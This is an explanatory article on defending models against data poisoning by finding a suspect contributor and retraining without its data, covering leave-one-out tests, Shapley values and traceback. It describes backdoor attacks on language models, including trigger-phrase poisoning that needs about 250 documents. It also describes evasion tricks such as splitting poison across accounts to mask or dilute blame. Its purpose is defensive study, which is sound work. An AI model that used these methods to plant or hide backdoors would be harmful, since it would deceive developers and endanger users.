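# Retraining a model without a suspected contributor's data as a defence against poisoning

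## Data poisoning by contributors and the idea of removing one

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from the examples in its training data, and few organisations write all of those examples themselves. They pay people to label images and text, keep users' conversations with a chatbot, crawl the public web, or train jointly with other organisations that hold data. A contributor is any person, device, account or organisation that supplies training data or model updates. Any contributor can attempt data poisoning, which means supplying material chosen to make the finished model misbehave. One defence is to identify the contributor who supplied the poison and replace the model with one trained without anything from that contributor, rather than removing only individual examples.

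### How contributions reach a model

In the simplest arrangement, the developer pools all contributions into one dataset, which a training algorithm processes in small batches. After each batch, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error on those examples. Examples from thousands of people change the same parameters, and the finished model contains no record of whose examples changed which ones.

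Crowdsourcing is a common way to fill such a pool. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe the classic form, in which a server sends each item, such as a document, to several workers and combines the values they return into one estimate, usually giving more weight to workers who tend to agree with the rest. Developers of language models crowdsource too, mainly for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two routes. Under direct submission, contributors hand over finished transcripts or question-and-answer pairs, so a malicious contributor writes both the prompts and the replies. Under hosted interaction, the developer runs a chatbot and keeps the conversations, so the contributor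 controls only the prompts and the model writes the replies.

Federated learning does without the pool. The contributors, here called clients, keep their data on their own machines (phones, say, or hospital servers) and a central server coordinates the training in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server broadcasts the current model, with parameters $\theta_t$, to the clients. Client $i$ trains that model for a while on its own $n_i$ examples, arrives at new parameters $\theta_{t+1}^{i}$ and sends them back. The server then aggregates what it has received, in the standard scheme by a weighted average:

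$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\theta_{t+1}^{i}, \qquad n = n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_k$$

If three clients hold 100, 100 and 200 examples and return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for some parameter, the new value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6, and the next round starts from it. A client can instead send only the change it made, $\theta_{t+1}^{i} - \theta_t$, which is called its model update. The server then adds the weighted average of the updates to $\theta_t$ and gets the same result. In large systems, the server samples some of the clients each round and averages over only those. The server never receives the clients' examples, and in the basic scheme it does not verify the $n_i$ each client reports, so a client can gain weight in the average by overstating the size of its dataset.

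### What poisoning does to a model

Untargeted poisoning makes a model worse in general. For example, a contributor to a system that rates the mood of texts might score every cheerful document as gloomy and vice versa. Fang and colleagues tested a more careful version of this attack on a real dataset in which 38 workers had scored 700 documents from −100 to 100. Their simulated attackers chose scores that would push the combined estimates as far as possible, up or down, from their values without the attack. With 10% of the workers malicious, the average estimation error under one widely used aggregation method rose to 93.69.

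Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on particular inputs without affecting its general performance. An attacker who wants a face-recognition lock to identify them as someone else could submit photographs of their own face labelled with that person's name. The system still recognises everybody else, so its accuracy on an ordinary test set hardly changes.

A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, built a small one from images of handwritten digits by adding a white patch to the corner of some images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelling all of those images 7. A classifier that learns the backdoor labels patched digits as 7 and classifies unpatched digits correctly. The usual measure of such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's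 target inputs on which the model produces the output the attacker wants. Backdoors are the hardest of these cases for a developer to notice, because someone who does not know the trigger will probably never use it.

### How little data an attacker needs

For years researchers measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe because even 0.1% of a web-scale corpus is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that controlling a small percentage of a dataset could be cheap. Many large image datasets of the time were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the pictures afresh. Some of the addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy the domain and serve a different picture. The paper estimated that 60 US dollars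 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each had hundreds of millions of images. For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Earlier work had found 0.01% enough for some attacks. The researchers warned the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets adopted a check that exposes swapped files.

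The percentage of poisoned data was a poor guide to whether an attack would succeed in at least one important case. In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest experiment on the question up to then, run by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of text proportionate to its size, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Across 72 trained models, 100 documents were not enough, but 250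 worked at every size, although the largest models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where Souly and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. If that holds generally, larger datasets favour the attacker, who has more places to insert poisoned examples and still needs only about as many.

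How far this holds is less certain. Anthropic cautions in its account of the study that nobody yet knew whether larger models or more harmful behaviours would follow the pattern, and the experiments did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors planted in the first stage of training did survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. The effect was weak at the lowest dose, 2,500 documents, where the model misbehaved on 1.4% of triggered prompts in a single training run. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that text planted in public comment sections could reach the training set through 0.13% of the documents in Common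 Crawl, a public archive of web pages, even after the usual filtering. In its experiments, though, fine-tuning on clean data weakened the planted preference, and more so in larger models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied a different attack, which shifts a model's attitudes through innocuous-looking text, and found that the percentage of poisoned data mattered rather than the absolute amount. The number of documents an attack needs is therefore not fixed at 250, but a single contributor could supply that many in an afternoon.

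### Why inspecting the data can fail

The obvious defence is to screen the contributions, by hand or with software, and discard the bad ones. Furukawa and Oprea tested automated screening on crowdsourced fine-tuning data. Their poisoned examples were ordinary-looking exchanges about mathematics, meant to make the model leak other contributors' questions rather than to install a backdoor. They mixed 100 of these into 5,040 clean examples and ran each of three anomaly detectors on the questions alone, the answers alone and the two together. They also had a language model judge the quality of every question-answer pair.

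Each detector's score is its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and runs from 0 for a detector that finds no poisoned examples to 1 for a perfect one. The best detector, which used only the answers, had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, giving an F1 of 0.378. It missed about 61 of every 100 poisoned examples, and nearly two thirds of the examples it flagged were clean. The language-model judge scored 0.024, and five of the ten configurations scored 0.

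A detector with a recall of 0.388 would do little against an attack that needs a fixed number of examples. If the attacker needed 250 poisoned documents to get through, supplying about 410 would make up for the ones removed. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that a filter for web text would need near-perfect recall. Knowing the attack in advance does not always help. Draganov and colleagues gave some of their filters a full description of the poison, and none of the filters whose detection rates they report caught more than 6% of it.

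Whether an example does harm can also depend on the data around it, so reading examples more carefully would not solve the problem. Clarke and colleagues first trained their digit classifier on 500 patched and mislabelled images, along with correctly labelled images of other digits. The backdoor was weak: on test images of those other digits, the patch produced a seven 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. They explain that the patch and the digits 0 to 4 had always appeared together in the first training set, so the model had no reason to associate the label 7 with the patch in particular until the clean images showed those digits without it. An auditor who examined the poisoned images in isolation, or even trained a trial model on them, would have found little to worry about. Retraining without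 the 9,000 clean images would also weaken the backdoor, so an auditor could wrongly blame the person who contributed them.

### The defence as two problems

Suppose there are $k$ contributors, numbered 1 to $k$. The training data from contributor $i$ form the sub-dataset $D_i$, and the full data are $D = D_1 \cup D_2 \cup \dots \cup D_k$. Every record is labelled with its contributor's number, so a sentence that two people submit independently counts as two records, one in each sub-dataset. The learning algorithm $A$ turns data into a model. The developer has the model $A(D)$, and $A(D \setminus D_i)$ is the model that the same procedure would have produced if contributor $i$ had never taken part. In federated learning, $A$ stands for the whole sequence of rounds, and $D$ exists only as parts held by the clients. Training usually involves randomness in the starting parameters and batch order,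 so $A(D \setminus D_i)$ is one draw from a range of similar models.

The defence then requires the developer to identify the contributor $i$, or several contributors if attackers work together, and to obtain $A(D \setminus D_i)$, or something close enough to it, at an affordable cost. Solving only one of these problems is of little use. If the developer removes the wrong contributor's data, even perfect retraining wastes money and discards good data while leaving the poison in the training set. Identifying the right contributor still leaves a poisoned model in service until the developer can replace it.

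Each training update starts from the parameters left by earlier updates, so a poisoned batch early in training alters what the model learns from everyone else's data afterwards. The same is true of rounds of federated learning. One therefore cannot obtain the second model simply by subtracting a contribution from the parameters, because its effects are not stored separately.

Filtering removes individual examples, normally before training, and keeps the rest of the contributor's data. Removing a contributor takes out their entire sub-dataset, including poisoned examples that no detector recognised and any honest ones the attacker sent as cover. Working by contributor can also make better use of weak evidence. If all 100 poisoned examples in the fine-tuning experiment had come from one account among many, the best detector's correct detections would have been concentrated in that account,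 while its false alarms would have been spread across the others.

The other related defence is an aggregation rule that tolerates bad clients. If five clients send the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 21 for a parameter, the mean is 5 but the median is 1, so a server that takes medians can limit the attack without identifying the attacker. This works only while the attackers are a minority, and it can also reduce the influence of an honest client whose data are unusual. Fang and colleagues proposed two defences for crowdsourced labels, one that keeps every worker and one that removes suspects. The first splits the workers on an item into groups, averages within each group and takes the median of those averages. The second estimates how strongly each worker influences the result and removes the suspects before computing the estimates. The second is closer to retraining without a suspect's data, but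 recomputing a table of labels is quick, while retraining a large model may be very expensive.

### Provenance records

All of this assumes that the developer knows which training examples make up $D_i$. A provenance record is metadata that ties a training example to its origin and is protected against forgery. Without such records, the developer cannot divide the data into sub-datasets, and a developer who discovers one poisoned document cannot identify what else the same contributor supplied. A provenance-based defence proposed in 2017 groups training examples by origin and compares models trained with and without each group.

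NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued jointly with other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a cryptographically signed database in which users can add entries but cannot alter old ones. One stated purpose of the database is to help identify the sources of maliciously modified data. The approach relies mainly on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. A signature shows who vouched for a given version. Under the guidance, the original supplier should sign the data, anyone who revises them should sign the revision, and permanent alterations, such as cropping an image, should be stored as new entries with the change noted.

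The defence depends as much on protecting the metadata against forgery as on having it. An attacker who can rewrite the origin field can move poison into an honest contributor's sub-dataset, and the developer will then remove the wrong contributor's data. Even if the record is sound, the NSA quotes a caution that such metadata cannot show whether a piece of content is true. A signature also identifies an account, not the person behind it, so one attacker could control several accounts under fake identities.

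On the open web it is often unclear what to record as the contributor. The domain name is the obvious choice, but a domain can change owners between the day someone lists a picture and the day someone else downloads it. The lapsed domains that Carlini and colleagues priced had changed hands in that interval, or could have. If the poison is in planted comments, the domain identifies the site's owner rather than the commenter, so removing that domain's sub-dataset would discard the host's own content and leave the commenter's text from every other site. In federated learning, the server can record and sign a history of exactly which client account sent which update in which round, but the examples behind the updates stay with the client.

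## Testing a contributor by training with and without its data

If a developer can divide the training data by contributor, the most direct way to find out whether one contributor did harm is to retrain the model without that contributor's data and see whether it improves. This is called the leave-one-out test. Because it only compares two trained models, it works with any learning algorithm, and the developer does not need to know what poisoned data looks like.

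### What the test measures

Let $V$ be a score for a finished model, where higher is better. A common choice is accuracy on a trusted set, a small set of examples known to be clean. The leave-one-out value of contributor $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = V\big(A(D)\big) - V\big(A(D \setminus D_i)\big)$$

If the model trained on all the data is 82% accurate and the one trained without contributor $i$'s data is 90% accurate, then $\Delta_i$ is −8 percentage points and contributor $i$ becomes a suspect. A positive value means the contributor's data helped. Training is partly random, so a small negative value may be due to chance, and acting on it may mean accusing an honest contributor.

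Ghorbani and Zou (2019) point out in *What is your data worth?* that the value of a piece of data depends on the learning algorithm, the performance score and the rest of the training data. A sub-dataset that looks harmful under one score can therefore look harmless under another.

### From single emails to whole contributors

Reject on Negative Impact, an early version of the test published in 2008, tested one example at a time to protect an email spam filter that learns from its user's incoming mail. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail.

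To judge a new email, the defence randomly draws 20 messages from the existing mail for training and 50 for validation. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another with the new email added, then counts how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong. It repeats this for a total of five draws and rejects the email if the average increase in errors is large. One email can have a visible effect in a training set of 21 messages, but it rarely would in a set of 10,000.

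In preliminary experiments, training on a dictionary-attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple threshold caught all the attack emails without rejecting any others. The defence failed against a focused attack, which aims to block one particular email that the user will receive later. The validation messages did not include that email, so testing on them did not reveal the damage.

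In 2017, *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, applied the comparison to groups of examples with a common origin. In their typical case, sensors send readings to a central system, and an attacker has taken over some of the sensors but cannot forge the provenance records. The developer keeps or discards all the readings from a sensor together. Their combined effect is easier to see than the effect of one reading, and the developer needs only one comparison per sensor instead of one per reading.

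Their first algorithm requires a trusted set, which the developer can get by checking some data by hand or by using a source in a controlled setting. It has four steps:

1. Set the trusted set $T$ aside and divide the remaining, untrusted data $U$ by contributor.
2. Train one model on all of $U$ and another on $U \setminus D_1$, the same data without the first contributor's.
3. Measure the accuracy of both models on $T$. If the second model is more accurate, flag the first contributor and delete $D_1$ from $U$ permanently.
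4. Do the same for the next contributor, using whatever is left of $U$.

The rule has no margin, so even a tiny improvement leads to removal. The order in which the developer tests contributors can also matter, because earlier removals change the data against which later contributors are tested.

### Testing without a trusted set

The second algorithm is for developers who cannot verify any of their data. They split each contributor's data at random, half for training and half for evaluation. For each contributor, they train one model on all the training halves and another without that contributor's half. They then evaluate both models on the evaluation halves of everybody else. If the model trained without the contributor does better, both halves of that contributor's data go. (Anyone implementing this should follow the description in the paper's text. The last step of the printed pseudocode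 deletes the other contributors' evaluation data instead.)

Baracaldo and colleagues use a small example to show why the suspect's data have to leave the evaluation set too. Each data point has one number $x$ and a label $y$, which is 0 or 1. Honest points follow $P(y=1 \mid x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, so label 1 is the likelier one exactly when $x$ is above 0, and a good classifier puts its decision boundary there. One compromised source adds points at $x = 1$ and $x = 10$, all with the label 0. A logistic regression model then gives these results:

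| Training data | Evaluation data | Decision boundary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 2.84 | 82% |
| Without the suspect | Everything | −0.20 | 78% |
| Without the suspect | Without the suspect | −0.20 | 93% |

Removing the poisoned points from training moves the boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to where it should be, but measured accuracy falls by four points. This is because the evaluation set still contains the poisoned points at $x = 1$, which the attacker falsely labelled 0. The poisoned model labels them 0 and is marked correct, while the repaired model labels them 1 and is marked wrong. If the developer also removes the suspect's points from the evaluation set, the repaired model scores 93%, and the developer can see that the source was harmful. The comparison is slightly inexact, because the poisoned model's 82% comes from the full evaluation set, while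 the algorithm would score both models on the reduced one.

This protection covers only one suspect at a time. If two compromised sources use the same false labels, the second source's points stay in the evaluation set while the developer tests the first, and they can hide the improvement in the same way. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently and leave collusion to future work. They report testing this second algorithm only on the toy example.

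### How well it worked

The main experiments used the first algorithm with a support vector machine, a simple classifier. The simulated attack flipped the labels of legitimate points and moved the points towards the other class. Compromised devices sent only poison, while honest devices sent only clean data. Baracaldo and colleagues measured the final accuracy on 5,000 separate clean points and averaged it over 20 repetitions. They compared the results with those of a later, calibrated version of Reject on Negative Impact.

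The first experiments used 1,000 training points, 200 of them poisoned, and trusted sets of different sizes. Without a defence, the attack reduced the model's accuracy by 20% on average. The defence was better than no defence only with at least 120 trusted points. With 280, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained on the clean data alone. A second set of experiments used a different attack and images of the handwritten digits 0 and 4. There, 90 trusted points helped a great deal, and 150 worked nearly as well as perfect detection. But that training set had only 120 points, so the developer would have needed to verify almost as much data as the model learned from.

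They also varied how many data points each device sent and what share of the devices the attacker controlled. These are some of the resulting accuracies, in per cent:

| Points per device | Devices compromised | Clean data only | No defence | Removal by device | Calibrated Reject on Negative Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 87.32 | 68.44 | 80.18 | 73.47 |
| 10 | 50% | 84.61 | 50.00 | 67.01 | 50.00 |
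| 10 | 70% | 76.90 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| 50 | 10% | 93.06 | 85.79 | 83.43 | 89.04 |
| 50 | 50% | 92.47 | 50.00 | 83.25 | 50.00 |
| 50 | 70% | 91.36 | 50.00 | 56.29 | 50.00 |
| 70 | 10% | 92.87 | 87.82 | 87.99 | 90.09 |
| 70 | 50% | 92.63 | 50.00 | 71.97 | 50.00 |
| 70 | 70% | 92.56 | 50.00 | 59.77 | 50.00 |

The defence usually raised accuracy, often by more than 20 percentage points. But when 10% of devices were compromised, it lowered accuracy from 85.79% to 83.43% with 50 data points per device, and gained almost nothing with 70. Testing single examples did better in both cases. With so few compromised devices, most of the devices tested are honest, and a rule without a margin will probably discard some of them by accident. Each such mistake does more harm when the device has supplied more data, and the paper warns about false positives of this kind.

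The paper's text and table seem to disagree about heavy attacks. According to the text, neither defence improved accuracy once the attacker controlled half the devices or more, but the table shows clear gains at 50% and some gains at 60% and 70%. Both may be right, because the text refers to an experiment with 100 points per device and the table covers smaller contributions. The table's results are also too erratic to support an exact threshold at which the defences stop working. With 50 points per device, the defended model reached 83.25% accuracy when half the devices were compromised but only 72.84% when a fifth were.

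The conditions in these experiments also favoured the defence. The attacks were designed to lower overall accuracy, which the test measures, and no compromised device sent honest data to disguise its attack.

### The number of training runs

As printed, the first algorithm trains two models for each contributor, or $2k$ in total. A developer who keeps the better model after each comparison needs only $k + 1$ runs. The first run uses all the data and produces a reference model, and each contributor then requires one more run without their data. If the new model is better, it becomes the reference for the next comparison; otherwise the old reference stays. After the last comparison, the reference is the cleaned model, trained on exactly the data that remain.

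With 1,000 contributors and a model that trains in an hour, the procedure takes 1,001 hours, or about six weeks on one machine. If each contributor supplied 100 examples, testing every example separately would take 100,001 hours, more than eleven years. For a language model whose training occupies a data centre for weeks, even a few extra runs may be too expensive.

The number of contributors therefore matters more than the amount of data. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo-Based Machine Unlearning*, Nguyen, Oikawa and colleagues (2022) consider a phishing detector that learns from several feeds of suspicious web addresses, each of which might contain bad data. Although there may be only a few feeds, the researchers still regard repeated retraining as impractical and instead estimate the effect of removing a feed.

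### Two contributors with the same poison

The leave-one-out test can miss poison that more than one contributor supplies, an effect called masking, and more computing time does not fix this. Suppose that two contributors supply the same poison and that the data from either one is enough for the attack to work. The model's accuracy is 95% with only honest data and 75% with poison from one or both contributors. If the developer removes the first contributor's data and retrains, the second contributor's poison keeps accuracy at 75%, so $\Delta_1 = 0$. Removing only the second contributor's data likewise gives $\Delta_2 = 0$. Both contributors pass the test, although removing both sets of data would raise accuracy by 20 points.

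Redundancy causes masking whether the data are good or bad. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) notes that leave-one-out valuation fails for an example once the dataset contains an exact copy of it. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) prove an exact version of this for a simplified setting in which the data fall into groups and the model learns as much from one member of a group as from the whole group. If every group in this setting has at least two members, the leave-one-out value of every example is zero.

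An attacker can defeat this test with little effort. If 250 poisoned documents are enough, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, an attacker could submit that many from each of two accounts. Removing one account's data would still leave enough for the attack to work. A developer could test pairs of contributors instead, but 1,000 contributors form 499,500 pairs, and the attacker could defeat that test too by submitting another 250 documents from a third account.

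Leave-one-out testing can overstate the damage when the poisoned documents are split among accounts that each supply too few for the attack to work. If an attack needs 200 documents and two accounts supply 100 each, removing either account stops the attack. Each account then has a leave-one-out value of −20 points, and the two values add up to twice the actual damage.

Masking probably contributes to the poor results when most devices are compromised. Baracaldo and colleagues attribute those results to both models in each comparison having learned from largely poisoned data. They suggest instead training a model on trusted data alone, then adding one contributor's data and checking whether the model gets worse. Other attackers cannot mask the damage in this test, because neither model is trained on their data. But the developer would need enough trusted data to train a usable model, and a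 contributor who supplied only part of a poison dose would still pass.

### Dividing the blame with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, takes account of every combination of contributors instead of only the full set. Let $v(S)$ be the score of a model trained on the data of the contributors in the set $S$. The Shapley value of contributor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,k\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{k-1}{|S|}}$$

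The numerator is the change in the score when $i$ joins the group $S$. The binomial coefficient is the number of groups of that size, so the formula averages the change over all groups of each size and then over the sizes. Equivalently, $\phi_i$ is the average change in the score when $i$ joins, if the contributors join one at a time in random order.

In the masking example, keep the honest data in place throughout and let the two attackers join in either order. If the first attacker joins first, accuracy falls by 20 points, and the second attacker changes nothing. If the second joins first, the roles are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each attacker −10 points:

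$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(75 - 95) + (75 - 75)\big] = -10, \qquad \phi_2 = -10$$

Each account gets half the blame, −10, and the two halves add up to the real damage. When the attack needs both accounts, each again gets −10, whereas the leave-one-out test gave each of them −20.

An attacker can dilute this blame too, by supplying the same poison from $m$ accounts so that each account's share is $-20/m$ points. Ten fake identities would each have a Shapley value of −2, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. Bai and Zhi's model likewise divides a group's value evenly among its $m$ interchangeable members. When contributors are paid for good data, the same rule rewards copying. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) shows that someone who submits a copy of a dataset receives half of its value.

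The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because each set $S$ requires its own trained model and $k$ contributors form $2^k$ sets. Five contributors form 32 sets, ten form 1,024 and twenty form more than a million. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) therefore calls the exact calculation computationally infeasible.

Ghorbani and Zou approximate the Shapley value by sampling. Their method shuffles the contributors, adds them to the training data one at a time, retrains after each addition and records the change in the score. It stops a pass early if the score is close to that of the full dataset, and counts the remaining changes as zero. It repeats this with new shuffles and averages each contributor's changes. For twenty contributors, a hundred shuffles need at most about 2,000 training runs instead of a million, which is still far more than the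 21 runs of the leave-one-out test.

Ghorbani and Zou found mislabelled examples with fewer inspections when they used Shapley values than when they used leave-one-out values. The leave-one-out values worked reasonably well for one of the three models and about as badly as random checking for the other two. In another experiment, they treated 22 British health centres as the contributors to a model that predicts colon cancer, and the centre in Nottingham received a clearly negative value. They found no sign of sabotage there, but the patient population was unusual. Older patients are generally more likely to receive the diagnosis, and age was the model's strongest predictor, yet the healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly in age. An honest contributor can therefore have a negative value because its data are unlike everyone else's.

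In federated learning, the server has each client's update for the round, so it can average any subset of the updates and score the resulting model without further training. This takes less computation than full retraining, but it misses the effects of the client's earlier updates, which are already in the model at the start of the round.

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tested an approximate Shapley value of this type on five clients, one with false labels, that jointly trained an image classifier. They rescaled the scores to add up to 1, so an average client scores 0.2. Under ordinary averaging, the scores did not distinguish the attacker, which scored 0.192 while the four honest clients scored between 0.191 and 0.222, with standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.06. A much simpler measure, based on the angle between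 each client's update and the combined update, gave 0.188 for the attacker and 0.203 for every honest client, with deviations of 0.001 or less. They used only five clients partly because most scores of this kind shrink towards zero as the number of clients grows.

Pejo and colleagues also showed that a client who saw the other clients' updates and 1 to 3% of the server's validation data could craft an update that lowered a chosen rival's score.

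### Scoring contributors in open training runs

The idea has found a practical use in training runs that anyone may join over the internet. Their organisers do not know who the participants are, so they need a quick way to decide whose work to accept and reward. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a system for this called Gauntlet. In each round, every participant, or peer, submits an update $\Delta_p$ to the current model $\theta_t$. A validator, which is a computer that checks submissions, applies one peer's update on its own and measures how much the model's loss (its prediction error) falls on a random batch of text $B$:

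$$\text{LossScore}_p = L(\theta_t, B) - L(\theta_t - \beta\,\Delta_p,\, B)$$

Here $\beta$ is a small step size. If the update lowers the loss from 3.10 to 3.08, the peer scores 0.02, and if the update raises it to 3.15, the peer scores −0.05. The comparison adds one contribution instead of leaving one out, and takes two short evaluations rather than a training run. Zeno, an older aggregation rule for federated learning, uses a similar score. As Pejo and colleagues describe it, the server measures how much each client's model reduces the loss on a trusted dataset, subtracts a penalty for size and averages only the best-scoring models.

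The validator tries each update separately on the same starting model, so two identical harmful updates would both score badly, and neither could mask the other. But identical useful updates would both score well, which tempts peers to copy each other's work or register twice. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own portion of the data every round. An update trained on that portion should reduce the loss there more than on random text, and peers whose updates repeatedly fail to do so lose standing.

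The raw scores are so noisy that the same peer with the same strategy can get quite different scores in neighbouring rounds. The ranking of peers within a round is more reliable, so Gauntlet keeps a running rating based on rankings, like the ratings of players in a game. In its first public run, which trained a language model of 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, the validators could compare five peers per round, and the system combined the updates of the fifteen peers with the highest overall scores.

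Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) later used the system on a much larger scale in *Covenant-72B*, training a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 different peers took part. On average, 24.4 were active in a round, and the system accepted 16.9 of their updates.

These runs show that scoring contributions is practical even for a large model, but they provide little evidence about deliberate poisoning. The simulations in the 2025 paper covered a peer that processed extra data and one that had fallen behind, and in both cases the ratings moved as intended. The paper lists two remaining dangers: malicious behaviour that the scores do not detect, and a single destructive update that arrives before the peer's rating has fallen. To limit the second danger, the system rescales updates so that no peer can dominate a round by submitting a very large one. Gauntlet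 also scores each round separately, so a low score does not undo the peer's earlier contributions.

### Why overall accuracy misses a backdoor

If the trusted set contains no inputs with the backdoor's trigger, the poisoned and clean models get almost the same score, and $\Delta_i$ is close to zero for the attacker as well as for the other contributors. Adding more ordinary examples to the trusted set would not help.

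Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, provide a direct illustration. In their experiments, sixteen participants fine-tuned a language model together by exchanging updates with their neighbours. One of them planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a particular word. They ran the training once with no defence and once with an ideal defence that knew the attacker and rejected exactly its updates. For one of the two models they tried, these were the results:

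| Fine-tuning data | Attacker's updates | Loss on ordinary text | Attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Included | 1.236 | 48.15% |
| Alpaca | Excluded | 1.239 | 1.67% |
| Dolly-15k | Included | 1.372 | 52.96% |
| Dolly-15k | Excluded | 1.365 | 0.00% |

On the Alpaca data, excluding the attacker made the loss slightly worse. A developer who relied on the loss would have kept the attacker and perhaps rewarded it. On the Dolly data, excluding the attacker improved the loss by 0.007, which would be hard to tell from chance. The second model showed the same pattern, with exclusion worsening the loss on one dataset and barely improving it on the other.

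The test can work if $V$ measures the harmful behaviour, for example as the share of triggered inputs on which the model does *not* do what the attacker wants. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of $V$ matters, using a language model that answers science questions and has a planted backdoor. The model gave the attacker's wrong answer to 80.9% of the triggered questions but still answered about 94% of the harmless control questions correctly.

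They then ranked the training examples by estimated influence, using a method that follows the training process and doesn't retrain the model. On a scale where 1 means that every poisoned example comes first, the ranking scored 0.481 when they measured influence on the loss over the model's whole response, and 0.872 when they measured influence on the model's preference for the attacker's answer. Removing the top 10% of examples in the second ranking and retraining cut the attack success rate to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. To use such a measure, the developer needs at least a few inputs that set off the backdoor, and usually gets them only after someone has seen the model fail.

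## Tracing a contributor from an observed failure

Suppose a driver-assistance system reads a stop sign as a speed limit, and an engineer finds a yellow sticker on the sign. The developer has an input $x$ and the wrong label $y$ that the model gave it. The developer can then ask whose data caused this output, rather than whose data lowers the model's average accuracy. Working back from a failure to the contributors responsible is called traceback. A backdoor can completely change the output on $x$ while barely changing average accuracy, so the effect of the attacker's data is much easier to see on $x$.

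A convenient measure is the model's loss on the failed pair, $\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the wrong label $y$. If $p$ is 0.99, the loss is 0.01. If removing one contributor's data brings $p$ down to 0.02, the loss rises to 3.9. A higher loss is an improvement here because $y$ is the label the attacker wanted.

A failure does not prove that anyone poisoned the data. Models make ordinary mistakes, an attacker can sometimes fool a clean model by altering only the input, and someone could falsely report a failure to incriminate a contributor. Traceback also covers only the failure being investigated, so if two attackers have planted unrelated backdoors, tracing one does not help find the other.

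### Removing candidates and checking the failure

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced traceback for deep neural networks. They first tried scoring each training example with influence functions, which use derivatives of the loss to estimate the example's effect on an output. On a backdoored classifier of small photographs, precision and recall both stayed below 69%. For a model trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They attributed the poor accuracy to the fact that an attack needs a critical mass of poisoned examples, each of which contributes little.

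Their own method therefore tests groups of examples and needs only a yes-or-no answer about each group:

1. Treat all training examples as suspects and cluster them by their effect on the model's parameters.
2. Approximately unlearn one cluster, by making a few updates to the finished model instead of retraining it.
3. If the model's behaviour on the failed input does not change, clear that cluster.
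4. Cluster the remaining suspects again and repeat until no more can be cleared.

The developer then looks up the remaining examples in the provenance records to find who supplied them. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, the method achieved more than 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall. Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has poisoned at most half of the training data.

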